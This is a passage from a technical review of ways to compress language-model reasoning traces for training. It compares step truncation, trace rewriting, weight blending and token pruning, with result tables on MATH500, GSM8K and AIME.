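Even the shortest correct samples from QwQ-32B-Preview contained some rechecking. Selecting or scoring whole samples can't remove it, so Chen and colleagues cut it out of the samples.

### Three rules for where to stop

They had Llama-3.3-70B split each response into solutions, then shortened the correct samples by one of three rules:

- First-correct: end the trace after the first solution that reaches the right answer.
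- Reflection: also keep the next solution that reaches the right answer, as a check.
- Diverse: after the first correct solution, keep adding solutions for as long as each one uses a new strategy.

The first solution is usually right, so most first-correct traces contain only one, and a model trained on them might go back to answering like a conventional model. The reflection rule is a precaution against this. The diverse rule is based on how QwQ checks its work. Its second solution often repeats the method of the first, while the third more often tries something new.

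As an example, take a GSM8K problem in which Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, and the question asks for the total. Suppose a model writes this trace:

| Solution | Text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Half of 48 is 24, so the answer is 24. | Wrong |
| 2 | Wait, I need both months. Adding April's 48 gives 72. | Right |
| 3 | Let me check: 48 + 24 = 72. | Right, same method |
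| 4 | Or take one and a half times April: 1.5 × 48 = 72. | Right, new method |
| 5 | Adding once more, 48 + 24 = 72. | Right, same method |

The first-correct rule keeps solutions 1 and 2. Solution 1 is wrong, but it has to stay because solution 2 uses the 24 from it. The reflection rule keeps solutions 1 to 3. The diverse rule also keeps only 1 and 2, because it stops when solution 3 repeats a method. It therefore never reaches solution 4, the only independent check. A more careful editor might keep 1, 2 and 4.

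The diverse rule can also keep the most text. In QwQ's 901-token answer to "2 plus 3", it keeps 187 tokens because the second and third solutions each introduce a new strategy. The first-correct rule keeps 39 tokens and the reflection rule keeps 148.

### Results on MATH500

For each question and rule, Chen and colleagues kept the shortest edited trace from the ten samples. They used it as the chosen response in SimPO training, with the longest unedited sample as the rejected one.

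| Chosen response | Tokens in training trace | Solutions in training trace | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 tokens | Solutions per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 93.0% | 2,408 | 3.2 |
| Shortest sample, unedited | 1,051 | 2.5 | 92.4% | 1,872 | 2.5 |
| First-correct | 681 | 1.1 | 91.0% | 1,016 | 1.4 |
| Reflection | 879 | 1.9 | 92.8% | 1,331 | 1.9 |
| Diverse | 857 | 1.6 | 91.8% | 1,286 | 1.7 |

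Editing clearly shortens responses. The reflection model's responses were 29% shorter than those of the model trained on unedited short samples, and it got two more questions right. The first-correct model's responses were the shortest, but it got ten fewer of the 500 questions right than the original model. Keeping one check recovered nine of those ten but added 315 tokens per response.

This suggests that a model can lose most of its repetition and still benefit from checking its work once. The evidence that the check helps is weak, though. It comes from one model, and each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so a gap of nine questions could be partly luck. The reflection traces are also longer than the first-correct ones, and the extra length may help for reasons unrelated to checking. The fairest comparison is between the reflection and diverse-solutions models,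 which wrote almost the same amount and differed by only five questions.

Chen and colleagues tested only the reflection model on other problem sets. On GSM8K, it used 46% fewer tokens and its accuracy rose 1.2 points. On GPQA, it used 35% fewer tokens and its accuracy fell half a point. On AIME 2024, it used 46% fewer tokens and solved 13 of the 30 problems instead of 14. Without the first-correct model's results on these sets, we can't tell whether the check matters more on harder problems.

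### Does the training data need a check after the answer?

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested first-correct editing with better controls in *STOP*. They drew four samples for each of 1,000 questions and selected correct traces of intermediate length. A rule-based program split the traces into segments, and Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled what each segment does. They then cut each trace after the first segment that gave the correct final answer. They compared SFT on these shortened traces with SFT on the same traces uncut and cut at a random point. They also tried traces from a larger model, DeepSeek-R1-0528.

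| Training traces | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | R1-Distill-Llama-8B, MATH500 | AIME 2024, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8%, 3,678 tokens | 87.9%, 3,413 tokens | 24 of 60 |
| Own, uncut | 87.6%, 2,989 tokens | 82.2%, 3,322 tokens | 34 of 60 |
| Own, random cut | 81.8%, 1,992 tokens | 74.0%, 1,628 tokens | 14 of 60 |
| Own, first-correct cut | 86.8%, 2,118 tokens | 87.7%, 2,168 tokens | 26 of 60 |
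| Larger model's, uncut | 27.8%, 6,436 tokens | 43.6%, 5,710 tokens | 4 of 60 |
| Larger model's, first-correct cut | 54.0%, 4,512 tokens | 43.0%, 5,487 tokens | 8 of 60 |

On MATH500, the first-correct cut saved around 40% of the tokens with very little loss of accuracy, while a random cut lowered accuracy by 6 to 14 points. (The paper's text gives 84.4% in one place where its table has 87.7%.) On AIME, however, training on uncut traces led to eight more solved problems than training on the cut ones, so the text after the answer may have been useful on hard questions. This is also weak evidence, because it comes from only 30 problems and two models.

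The trained models did not stop checking. On MATH500 problems of medium difficulty, checks fell from 31% of the Qwen model's segments before training to 24% after. The gap between its first final answer and the end of the trace shrank from about 12 segments to 6. First-correct traces still contain the checks that came before the answer, and a short round of SFT leaves much of the model's earlier checking behavior in place. The fear that a model will go back to conventional answers therefore seems exaggerated for SFT, though it is more reasonable for SimPO, which also trains against the long trace.

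Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pruning Improve Reasoning?*, deleted checks altogether. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to map which earlier steps each step depends on, then fine-tuned the same two models on traces with various steps removed. Compared with training on full traces, deleting every check raised average accuracy over five test sets from 57.7% to 62.9% for the Llama model and from 57.0% to 63.0% for the Qwen model. These results don't clearly show that checks are harmful, because about half of the gain came from AMC23, which has just 40 problems, and deleting only some of the checks left the Llama model slightly worse than full traces did. Responses also became only 6% and 10% shorter, so both models probably kept doing much of their usual checking.

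Other work tries to separate useful checks from useless ones. *LIMOPro* (2025) sorts steps into main reasoning, checks, second methods and error corrections, and deletes only low-importance steps outside the main reasoning. Pan and colleagues used a language model to judge their trained model's reasoning and found 62% fewer invalid reflections and 66% fewer redundant steps than in the base model's. In *ThinkPrune* (2025), which uses online RL, phrases that signal checking became only slightly less common after training, and an example trace still contained one check.

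A sensible default is to delete repeats of the same method but keep a checking step for questions where the model's first solution is often wrong. The samples already show how often that happens, so the practitioner can decide for each question.

### Having another model rewrite the trace

Cutting steps doesn't shorten the sentences that remain, but a second model can. Before long reasoning traces were common, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *C3oT*, used GPT-4 to reduce each human-written solution to the key information. They then fine-tuned Llama-2 on the long and short versions together, with one instruction for a detailed thought process and another for a brief one. At test time they used the brief instruction.

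On GSM8K, training on both long and short solutions shortened the 7B model's reasoning by 57% with little loss of accuracy. The model scored 36.9%, compared with 37.4% after training on only long solutions and 31.0% after training on only short ones. When Kang and colleagues dropped the separate instructions, accuracy fell to 34.5% and the reduction in length fell to 36%.

They also tried compressing the training solutions by 50% to 100%. Accuracy fell as compression increased, and the most compressed texts were ungrammatical. The best results came from using, for each question, the shortest version at which a model trained on similar text could still get the answer. This raised the 7B model's accuracy to 40.9% and shortened its reasoning by 71%.

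Whole-trace rewriting works badly on long traces. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Compress*, had Llama-3.1-70B compress 3,620 traces from DeepSeek-R1 in this way, and only 442 kept the original answer. Their own method works on one chunk at a time:

1. Split the trace at blank lines, with a minimum chunk length of, for example, 50 words.
2. Have Llama-3.1-70B write eight shorter versions of each chunk, with instructions to keep every check and even the mistakes.
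3. Discard the longest versions.
4. Working from the start, pick the version to which R1-Distill-Qwen-14B gives the highest probability, given the question and the chunks already chosen.
5. Keep the finished trace only if its answer still matches the original.

Step 4 keeps the chunks consistent with one another. Choosing versions at random instead lowered the 14B model's accuracy on MATH500 from 84.8% to 81.2% and made its responses 15% longer.

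Wang and colleagues argue that accuracy depends on keeping reflection, which they measure by counting words such as "wait" and "hmm". The original traces averaged 18.7 of these words, and a Qwen2.5-14B model trained on them scored 88.0% on MATH500. The model scored 84.8% when trained on R1-Compress traces, which averaged 14.6, and 65.8% when trained on C3oT traces, which averaged 0.15. But before training on any of these traces, it was a conventional model that rarely reflected, and it scored 79.8%. A lack of reflection can't explain why training on C3oT traces lowered that score by 14 points, so the training must have damaged something else.

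MACC, the method in *From Long to Lean* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), returns to rewriting whole traces, but does so over several rounds. GPT-4o mini shortens the model's own trace, then shortens the result, and continues until a round makes the text longer. The version before that round becomes the training example. Compressing gradually is meant to keep a model from writing more instead of less when its length limit is very tight. On the Natalia problem, the first round reduced the solution to three short lines, the second dropped the division of 48 by 2 but kept the 24, and later rounds changed nothing.

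The stopping rule depends only on length, although Yan and colleagues describe it as stopping once further compression harms accuracy. The choice of rewriting model also made a large difference. After two rounds with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the trained Llama-3.1-8B scored 50.9% on GSM8K with 60 tokens per answer. With GPT-4.1 nano, it scored 77.6% with 62 tokens. Rewrites that lead to similarly short answers can evidently differ a lot in how much useful reasoning they keep.

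### Traces of graded length

Ma, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *CoT-Valve*, get short traces without editing any text. They take two versions of a model, one that writes long traces and one that writes short solutions, and blend their weights:

$$\theta_\alpha = \theta_{\text{long}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{short}} - \theta_{\text{long}}).$$

Raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 gradually shortens the traces. Ma and colleagues sample traces for each question at several values of $\alpha$ and discard the wrong ones. They then train the long-reasoning model for one epoch on the set of traces from each value, going from the longest set to the shortest.

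On GSM8K, five such steps shortened QwQ-32B-Preview's output from 741 tokens to 226, while accuracy fell from 95.1% to 94.9%. The last step used human-written solutions. Training on those solutions alone for five epochs did worse on both measures, with 251 tokens and 92.2% accuracy.

Training on the shortest traces worked poorly for a small model. Llama-3.2-1B scored 43.8% on GSM8K when trained on human solutions of 116 tokens, 57.0% when trained on blended-model traces of 280 tokens, and 52.5% when trained on traces of 497 tokens. Ma and colleagues did not see this pattern in larger models.

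### Accuracy and length compared

The table compares all four methods, but the baseline differs between rows. Some studies compare the model trained on compressed traces with one trained on full traces, which isolates the effect of compression. Others compare it only with the model before training.

| Method | Trained model | Baseline | Test set | Accuracy | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3oT | Llama-2-7B | Full traces | GSM8K | 37.4% → 36.9% | −57% |
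| C3oT | Llama-2-13B | Full traces | GSM8K | 48.1% → 47.1% | −58% |
| R1-Compress | Qwen2.5-14B | Full traces | MATH500 | 88.0% → 84.8% | −11% |
| R1-Compress | Qwen2.5-14B | Full traces | AIME 2024 | 30.0% → 25.7% | −6% |
| R1-Compress | Qwen2.5-32B | Full traces | MATH500 | 93.0% → 92.4% | −15% |
| R1-Compress | Qwen2.5-32B | Full traces | AIME 2024 | 50.7% → 43.3% | +2% |
| CoT-Valve | Llama-3.2-1B | Full traces | GSM8K | 52.7% → 55.8% | −62% |
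| CoT-Valve | Llama-3.1-8B | Full traces | GSM8K | 76.3% → 77.1% | −42% |
| CoT-Valve | QwQ-32B-Preview | Before training | AIME 2024 | 46.7% → 43.3% | −32% |
| CoT-Valve | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Before training | GSM8K | 87.1% → 84.0% | −54% |
| CoT-Valve | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Before training | AIME 2024 | 46.7% → 36.7% | −27% |
| MACC | Qwen2.5-7B | Before training | MATH500 | 71.4% → 58.4% | −56% |
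| MACC | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Before training | MATH500 | 80.6% → 76.0% | −60% |
| MACC | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Before training | MATH500 | 90.2% → 86.8% | −45% |
| MACC | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Before training | AIME 2024 | 53.5% → 50.0% | −40% |

Compression lowers accuracy only a little on GSM8K. On harder problems it lowers accuracy more and shortens responses less. On AIME, the 32B model trained with R1-Compress wrote slightly longer responses than the one trained on full traces. Its correct answers were shorter, but it got more problems wrong, and wrong answers tend to be long. For the same reason, this model's reduction in length on MATH500 is 15% over all responses, compared with the 20% that Wang and colleagues report for correct answers only.

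Ma and colleagues also report that CoT-Valve beats the reflection method on AIME, using 4,630 tokens compared with 5,155, while each method solved 13 problems. But they limited responses to 8,192 tokens, and the original QwQ averaged 6,827 tokens in their test, compared with 9,481 in Chen and colleagues' test. The reflection method reduced tokens by 46% from its own baseline, and CoT-Valve by 32%.

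### Missing steps and unfamiliar text

Cutting only from the end of a trace is fairly safe, because every remaining step still has the text it relied on. Deleting from the middle can remove a fact that a later step uses. In the Natalia trace, removing the first solution, which is wrong, would leave "Adding April's 48 gives 72" without the number that 48 is added to. A model trained on many traces with such gaps may learn to state results it hasn't worked out.

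A dependency map helps avoid this. Zhao and colleagues consider deleting a step only if it has exactly one step before it and one after it in the map, and they rank these steps by how much harder the following text becomes to predict without them. *Graph-Based Chain-of-Thought Pruning for Reducing Redundant Reflections in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also prunes traces with a graph, then uses the pruned traces for SFT before preference training and RL. Another test is to have the model answer from the edited trace, but this can miss a gap if the model recomputes the missing fact without writing it out.

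Rewriting brings a different risk, since the new text may be unlike anything the trained model would write. Xu and colleagues' poor results from training on the larger model's traces are an extreme case. Even after the first-correct cut, training on those traces moved the Qwen model's token probabilities much further from their starting point than training on its own traces did. Truncation may also have contributed to the poor results, because the training software accepted at most 8,192 tokens per example. If many of the larger model's traces were longer, the students often trained on text with no ending, which would explain why their responses became so long.

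Some evidence suggests that rewritten text has the same problem. Yan and colleagues tried 20 combinations of rewriting model and number of rounds for each of three trained models. The less predictable the compressed text was, the lower the accuracy after training, with correlations from −0.56 to −0.81. Later rounds also make the text shorter, so the correlation doesn't prove that unfamiliar wording caused the losses. A practitioner can check for the problem before training by comparing the average log-probability per token of the edited traces with that of the model's own samples. If the edited traces score much lower, cutting the original text is safer than rewriting it.

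## Dropping low-importance tokens

Token pruning deletes single words from a reasoning trace rather than whole steps. Nothing needs rewording, but the shortened text isn't ordinary English, so a model trained on it has to learn a kind of shorthand. The best-known method of this type is *TokenSkip* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2025).

### The TokenSkip procedure

1. Have the model write a trace for each training question, and discard the traces with wrong answers.
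2. Score every token with LLMLingua-2, a small classifier that reads the whole trace at once. The score is its estimated probability that the token is worth keeping.
3. For each trace, pick a retention ratio $\gamma$ at random from 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. Keep that share of the tokens, choosing the highest-scoring ones and leaving them in their original order.
4. Build a training example from the question, the ratio, the pruned trace and the unpruned answer, with a separator token on each side of the ratio.
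5. Fine-tune the model on these examples with the SFT loss.
6. At use, put the desired ratio after the question. The model now writes shorthand by itself, so the classifier is no longer needed.

If $I(y_i)$ is the score of token $y_i$, step 3 keeps

$$\tilde y = \{\,y_i : I(y_i) \ge \tau_\gamma\,\},$$

where $\tau_\gamma$ is the $(1-\gamma)$ quantile of the scores in that trace. The published formula uses the $\gamma$-th percentile instead, which would keep a share of $1-\gamma$. This must be a misprint, since $\gamma$ is the share kept everywhere else in the paper.

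The scores below are for the sentence "So she sold 48 / 2 = 24 in May", from a solution to the Natalia problem. They are invented, and each word, number and symbol counts as one token.

| Token | So | she | sold | 48 | / | 2 | = | 24 | in | May |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.52 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.07 | 0.90 |

Setting $\gamma = 0.7$ removes the three lowest-scoring tokens, leaving "sold 48 / 2 = 24 May". Setting $\gamma = 0.5$ also removes "sold" and the equals sign, leaving "48 / 2 24 May". Real examples have similar gaps. In one of Xia and colleagues' training traces, "26-5=21" becomes "26 - 5 21", and their trained 14B model writes "9 2 = 18" when it multiplies nine eggs by two dollars. In real training, the threshold applies to the whole trace, so a wordy sentence loses more than an equation does.

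### Accuracy and length at each ratio

Xia and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of Qwen2.5, all conventional models that write a few hundred tokens per problem. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and freezes the rest, so training even the 14B model took only about two and a half hours on two consumer graphics cards.

| Model and test set | Original | $\gamma$ = 0.9 | $\gamma$ = 0.7 | $\gamma$ = 0.5 |
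|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K | 83.7%, 315 tokens | 83.2%, 263 | 80.1%, 233 | 74.4%, 171 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 91.4%, 298 tokens | 91.1%, 255 | 89.9%, 217 | 86.0%, 151 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, GSM8K | 93.1%, 313 tokens | 93.3%, 269 | 93.4%, 219 | 91.4%, 157 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 86.2%, 213 tokens | 86.1%, 198 | 82.5%, 150 | 78.2%, 113 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 48.6%, 503 tokens | 47.8%, 448 | 46.7%, 349 | 40.2%, 292 |

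The models follow the requested ratio closely. By comparison, the untrained Llama model shortened its GSM8K answers by only 11% when asked to halve its reasoning. Cutting off its output at about half length reduced its accuracy to 7%.

Larger models lose less accuracy. At a ratio of 0.5, the 3B model lost 9.3 points, the 7B model 5.4 and the 14B model 1.7. Xia and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models are better at finding shortcuts between the important tokens. GSM8K may also just be easy enough for a 14B model to solve with little written working.

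The MATH500 row is harder to interpret because Xia and colleagues reduced the output limit in proportion to the ratio. At a ratio of 0.5, the model had 512 tokens instead of 1,024, so the limit cut some answers short. With the full limit and ratios from 0.7 to 0.9, the model scored 1.3 to 2.6 points above the original model.

When Xia and colleagues added ratios below 0.5 (0.3 and 0.4) to the training data, the model followed them poorly and also became less reliable at the higher ratios.

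### Other ways to score a token

LLMLingua-2 learned from GPT-4's decisions about which words matter in ordinary text and was not trained on mathematics. Several groups have looked for a better score for token importance. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2025) proposed conditional token selection (CTS) in *Not All Tokens Are What You Need In Thinking*. In *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?*, Singh and Hakkani-Tür (2026) delete tokens one at a time and measure the effect on likelihood. In *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) estimate importance from the model's internal states, using a method called MIST.

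In the table, $x$ is the question, $a$ the final answer, and $y_1,\dots,y_T$ the tokens of the trace.

| Method | Score or rule for token $y_i$ |
|---|---|
| TokenSkip | $P_{\text{classifier}}(\text{keep} \mid y_1,\dots,y_T)$ |
| Surprisal | $-\log P(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$ |
| Entropy | $-\sum_v P(v \mid x, y_{<i}) \log P(v \mid x, y_{<i})$, over possible tokens $v$ |
| Attention (H2O) | $\sum_{t>i} A_{t,i}$, the attention weight from later positions |
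| CTS | $1/P(y_i \mid y_{<i}) - 1/P(y_i \mid x, a, y_{<i})$ |
| Greedy deletion | Delete the token whose removal leaves the highest likelihood, then repeat |
| MIST | $\alpha\,\phi_i + (1-\alpha)\,\psi_i$, necessity plus sufficiency |

Scoring tokens by surprisal marks predictable ones as redundant, which is a bad fit for arithmetic. After "48 / 2 =", a competent model gives "24" a probability close to 1, so this result gets one of the lowest scores in the sentence. The opening "So" scores much higher because many other words could have started the sentence. In Xia and colleagues' tests on GSM8K, surprisal did worse than LLMLingua-2, and letting GPT-4o choose the tokens did better than either.

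CTS measures how much more predictable a token becomes once the scoring model has seen the question and the answer. If the token's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.5, its score is 1/0.1 − 1/0.5 = 8. A rise from 0.5 to 0.9 scores only 1/0.5 − 1/0.9 ≈ 0.9, so the formula strongly favours tokens that were unlikely to begin with. Yuan and colleagues also trained the scoring model on 8 million tokens that DeepSeek-R1 had selected as essential from a set of 54 million. When they tested the two changes separately, conditioning on the question and answer helped more than the extra training.

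Greedy deletion scores whole subsets. If $K$ is the set of tokens still in the trace, each round removes

$$i^* = \arg\max_{i\in K}\, L\big(K \setminus \{i\}\big), \qquad L(K) = \log P(y_K, a \mid x).$$

A variant uses only the answer's likelihood, $\log P(a \mid x, y_K)$. Under the joint version, deleting an unlikely word also removes its low probability from the joint likelihood, so a surprising word that nothing later depends on is deleted early, whereas pruning by surprisal would keep it. On 1,000 GSM8K traces, pronouns were deleted first and equations last, and arithmetic written in words was deleted sooner than the same arithmetic in symbols.

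Cutting a 200-token trace in half takes about 15,000 likelihood evaluations if every remaining token is re-evaluated before each deletion, and cutting a 4,000-token trace in half takes about 6 million. Singh and Hakkani-Tür describe possible speed-ups, but without them the procedure isn't practical for the long traces of reasoning models.

MIST works with the hidden state $h_i$, the list of numbers the network holds at token $i$. Necessity is the drop in the answer's log-likelihood after setting that state to zero:

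$$\phi_i = \log P(a \mid x, y) - \log P(a \mid x, y \text{ with } h_i = 0).$$

Sufficiency is the gain from inserting the state into a run with no trace at all:

$$\psi_i = \log P(a \mid x, h_i \text{ inserted}) - \log P(a \mid x).$$

Running the model twice for every token would be slow, so Zhao and colleagues approximate both quantities layer by layer from gradients. For necessity, the approximation at one layer is the inner product $\langle \nabla_{h_i}\log P(a\mid x,y),\, h_i\rangle$. Two backward passes are enough to score every token in the trace, whatever its length.

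### How the scores compare after training

Zhao and colleagues trained models on traces pruned with six of these scores and averaged the results over ratios from 0.5 to 0.9. Each cell gives the change in accuracy, then the change in output length, relative to training on full traces. (Their table calls the accuracy changes relative, while their text calls them percentage points.)

| Score | Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | Mistral-7B, GSM8K | Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH500 | Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 |
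|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIST | −2.4, −21% | −1.3, −13% | +5.3, −9% | +1.2, −11% |
| TokenSkip | −4.3, −20% | −2.1, −10% | −4.1, −10% | −2.3, −14% |
| Gradient norm | −11.9, −9% | −9.2, −15% | −6.6, −4% | −3.8, −7% |
| Surprisal | −29.2, −18% | −39.5, −26% | −14.1, −9% | −14.1, −11% |
| Attention rollout | −35.1, −21% | −28.8, −23% | −4.2, 0% | −2.6, −8% |
| Attention (H2O) | −45.2, −22% | −32.6, −23% | −6.7, −5% | −6.6, −10% |

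Pruning by surprisal or attention does badly on GSM8K, and the gap is far too large to be noise. MIST's lead over TokenSkip is less certain. Over the same five ratios, Xia and colleagues' TokenSkip run on Qwen2.5-7B lost an average of 2.4 points on GSM8K while cutting length by 30%, whereas MIST lost about as much and cut length by 21%. The two groups' TokenSkip results differ by about as much as MIST and TokenSkip do within one group's tests.

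The output reductions are also modest. Pruning removed an average of 30% of the tokens from the training traces, but the trained models shortened their output by at most 26%, and those trained with MIST by only 9% to 21%.

Zhao and colleagues ran a comparison with random deletion on 100 MATH traces, using an untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B. Keeping the tokens with the highest necessity preserved the answer better than keeping random tokens, and the states with the highest sufficiency recovered more of the answer than random states did.

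Singh and Hakkani-Tür compared pruning methods by training Llama-2-7B on pruned traces from Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen2.5-7B. The methods were greedy deletion, TokenSkip, H2O, surprisal and a uniform rule that treats all tokens as equally important. On GSM8K, greedy deletion gave the highest accuracy at every ratio. Accuracy with surprisal and uniform deletion dropped sharply under heavy pruning, and TokenSkip fell between these two and greedy deletion. Results were similar on MATH and MMLU-Pro, a set of academic exam questions. The choice of tokens therefore matters for training, at least for short traces and a fairly weak student.

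### Longer answers from shorter training traces

TokenSkip does much worse on long traces. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned conventional models on 9,300 mathematics traces from DeepSeek-R1, after pruning them using different scores. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-14B on MATH500. When trained on full traces, the model reached 90.2% accuracy with 5,012 tokens.

| Target ratio | TokenSkip | CTS | Surprisal |
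|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 86.6%, 4,941 tokens | 91.6%, 4,703 | 84.4%, 5,023 |
| 0.8 | 83.4%, 5,549 tokens | 90.8%, 4,922 | 65.6%, 2,510 |
| 0.7 | 78.2%, 6,566 tokens | 86.4%, 3,310 | 60.4%, 2,511 |
| 0.6 | 62.8%, 8,595 tokens | 81.0%, 3,787 | 59.0%, 2,270 |
| 0.5 | 47.8%, 9,824 tokens | 75.6%, 2,036 | 53.6%, 1,998 |

When Yuan and colleagues pruned training traces with TokenSkip, the trained model's outputs grew longer as more tokens were removed. At a ratio of 0.5, the model used almost twice as many tokens as the one trained on full traces and solved barely half as many problems. The 7B model and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern.

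CTS kept slightly more tokens than its target, 58% instead of 50% at the lowest ratio. This doesn't explain its lead, because it scored 75.6% at 58% retention, while TokenSkip scored 62.8% at 62%. However, CTS preserved accuracy only at the two mildest ratios, where it saved between 2% and 6% of the tokens.

When Yuan and colleagues read the long outputs, they found models repeating the same phrases until they hit the limit of 32,768 tokens. They attribute the repetition to TokenSkip deleting tokens that help a model conclude its reasoning, and the deletions to LLMLingua-2's training on meeting transcripts.

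They also state that most responses reached the 32,768-token limit, with the 7B model at a ratio of 0.9 as the example. This can't be true on MATH500, where that model averaged 6,997 tokens, so at most about a fifth of its responses can have reached the limit. It could be true on AIME 2024, but it would be weak evidence about TokenSkip because the model trained on full traces already averaged 24,396 tokens there. The steady growth in length on MATH500 is much better evidence.

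The fault probably lies in what TokenSkip deletes, not in truncated training examples. Many examples may have lacked an ending, because training accepted at most 4,096 tokens and the R1 traces averaged roughly 5,800, judging by the set that Yuan and colleagues used for their scoring model. But heavier pruning lets more traces fit within the limit, so if truncation were the cause, heavier pruning should have made TokenSkip's outputs shorter, as it did with surprisal and CTS.

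### Entropy, numbers and random deletion

A more basic objection is that some scores may be no better than chance. Some researchers have used entropy to delete the text where the model was most certain, and others have used it to delete the text where the model was least certain. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compares both methods with random deletion on six reasoning models from the gpt-oss, Gemma 4 and Qwen3 families.

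The experiment involves no training. Each model wrote up to eight traces per question. The researchers deleted part of each trace, gave the model what was left, and made it answer within 64 tokens. They repeated this while keeping between 1% and 90% of the trace, then averaged accuracy over that range and divided it by accuracy with the full trace.

Entropy was of little use for selecting whole sentences. On AIME 2025, gpt-oss-20b scored 0.87 with random sentences, 0.74 with the lowest-entropy sentences and 0.81 with the highest. Selecting low-entropy sentences improved some models' scores on some test sets, usually by 0.02 or less, but other models' scores fell by much more.

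For single tokens the result was different. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B scored 0.49 with random tokens and 0.82 with low-entropy ones. Qwen3-14B and the smaller Gemma model showed similar gains on all three years of AIME, while the gpt-oss models did not. (The study counts the larger Gemma model among those that benefit, but its published AIME figures mostly duplicate the sentence-level ones.)

The study attributes these gains to numbers. The text before a digit in a calculation often determines that digit, so digits have low entropy. They also carry much of the content of a mathematical solution. On science questions and logic puzzles, the advantage of low-entropy tokens was small or absent for most models.

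To check the explanation, the researchers tried keeping only numbers, and keeping low-entropy tokens with the numbers excluded. Both failed badly on AIME. For example, one question asks for the smallest perfect cube that is the sum of three consecutive integers, which is 27. Given a tenth of the trace, gpt-oss-20b answered 27 from the low-entropy tokens but 729 from either of the other selections. "27" appeared several times among the numbers, but nothing marked it as the answer.

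The researchers then used activation patching. They ran the model on the full trace, saved its internal states, and copied those states into the positions of the kept tokens when it read the pruned trace. The table gives the share of the trace needed to retain 90% of full-trace accuracy on AIME 2025, averaged over the six models.

| Tokens kept | Text only | With original states |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Not reached | 9% |
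| Lowest entropy | 47% | 22% |
| Random | 73% | 32% |
| Lowest entropy, without numbers | Not reached | 70% |
| Highest entropy | 93% | 78% |

The study concludes that task information is spread along the whole trace, and the finding that a random third of the positions was enough supports this. But the information can't be evenly spread if number positions recover it so much more efficiently. The patching does show that the state at a number contains more than the number. A model that has read the full solution can store at "24" the fact that 24 is the number of clips sold in May. Pruning the training text deletes the surrounding words before the model reads the trace, which removes that fact with no way to restore it.

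### Which objections apply to trained models

Training a model to write pruned traces is harder in one way and easier in another than giving a frozen model a pruned trace to use.

Generating a pruned trace is harder than reading one because a frozen model can copy a result such as "24" that the original model worked out in full sentences, while a trained model has to produce it after writing less. A selection of tokens that passes the frozen test may therefore still be too sparse to learn from. However, training also makes the task easier by familiarizing the model with the shorthand. Bare digits confuse a model that has never seen such text, but thousands of examples might teach it to read and write them.

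We can thus infer little about TokenSkip from the random baseline in *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection*, because TokenSkip uses another score and trains the model, but the finding about numbers does carry over. In *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts*, Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 short traces pruned in several ways. Deleting 30% of the tokens by entropy or surprisal removed about 30% of the numbers, operators and logical words, the same share that random deletion would remove. LLMLingua-2 removed 15% of them and more of the common function words instead.

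For example, when asked to solve $-4 < 2(x-1) < 8$, a model trained on surprisal-pruned traces dropped the minus sign from $2(x-1)$, writing "2(x1)", and then got an upper bound of 8 instead of 5. The model trained on traces pruned with LLMLingua-2 wrote just as tersely but solved the problem.

Lyu and colleagues then repeated surprisal pruning but kept all mathematical tokens. At a target ratio of 0.5, average accuracy on GSM8K and MATH500 rose from 33.3% to 60.8%, compared with 49.0% for LLMLingua-2. The protected traces were probably longer, though, because their mathematical tokens could not be deleted. Even so, protecting numbers and operators seems to matter more than most of the differences between importance scores.

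Yuan and colleagues describe looping in trained models, and their objection has some independent support. Lyu and colleagues used LLMLingua-2 to keep 70% of the tokens in short traces, then trained Qwen2.5-7B on the result. Its answers to mathematics problems were 21% longer than after training on the full traces, and accuracy fell from 75.3% to 74.1%. When they selected tokens by surprisal instead, answers were 37% longer and accuracy fell to 15.8%.

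Xia and colleagues saw nothing like this, perhaps because they pruned each model's own traces, while Yuan and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues trained on traces from other sources. Models trained on outside traces had to learn an unfamiliar way of reasoning and an unfamiliar shorthand at the same time. Xia and colleagues also mixed in unpruned traces, which gave the model complete examples of how to finish. No study has separated the effects of these two differences.

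### When to delete tokens and when to delete steps

Lyu and colleagues applied the same three scores to tokens and to whole steps, averaging the token scores within each step. The table below shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and MATH500 together. Trained on full short traces, the model scored 67.1% with 528 tokens. The "step" and "token" headings in the paper's main table seem to be reversed, since two of its other tables give matching figures under the opposite label. The table below swaps them back.

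| Score | Target ratio | Deleting tokens | Deleting steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMLingua-2 | 0.7 | 59.4%, 404 tokens | 61.7%, 386 tokens |
| LLMLingua-2 | 0.5 | 49.0%, 377 tokens | 50.1%, 279 tokens |
| Entropy | 0.7 | 46.3%, 395 tokens | 58.3%, 356 tokens |
| Entropy | 0.5 | 31.2%, 299 tokens | 46.5%, 257 tokens |
| Surprisal | 0.7 | 42.2%, 402 tokens | 58.5%, 398 tokens |
| Surprisal | 0.5 | 33.3%, 313 tokens | 45.0%, 261 tokens |

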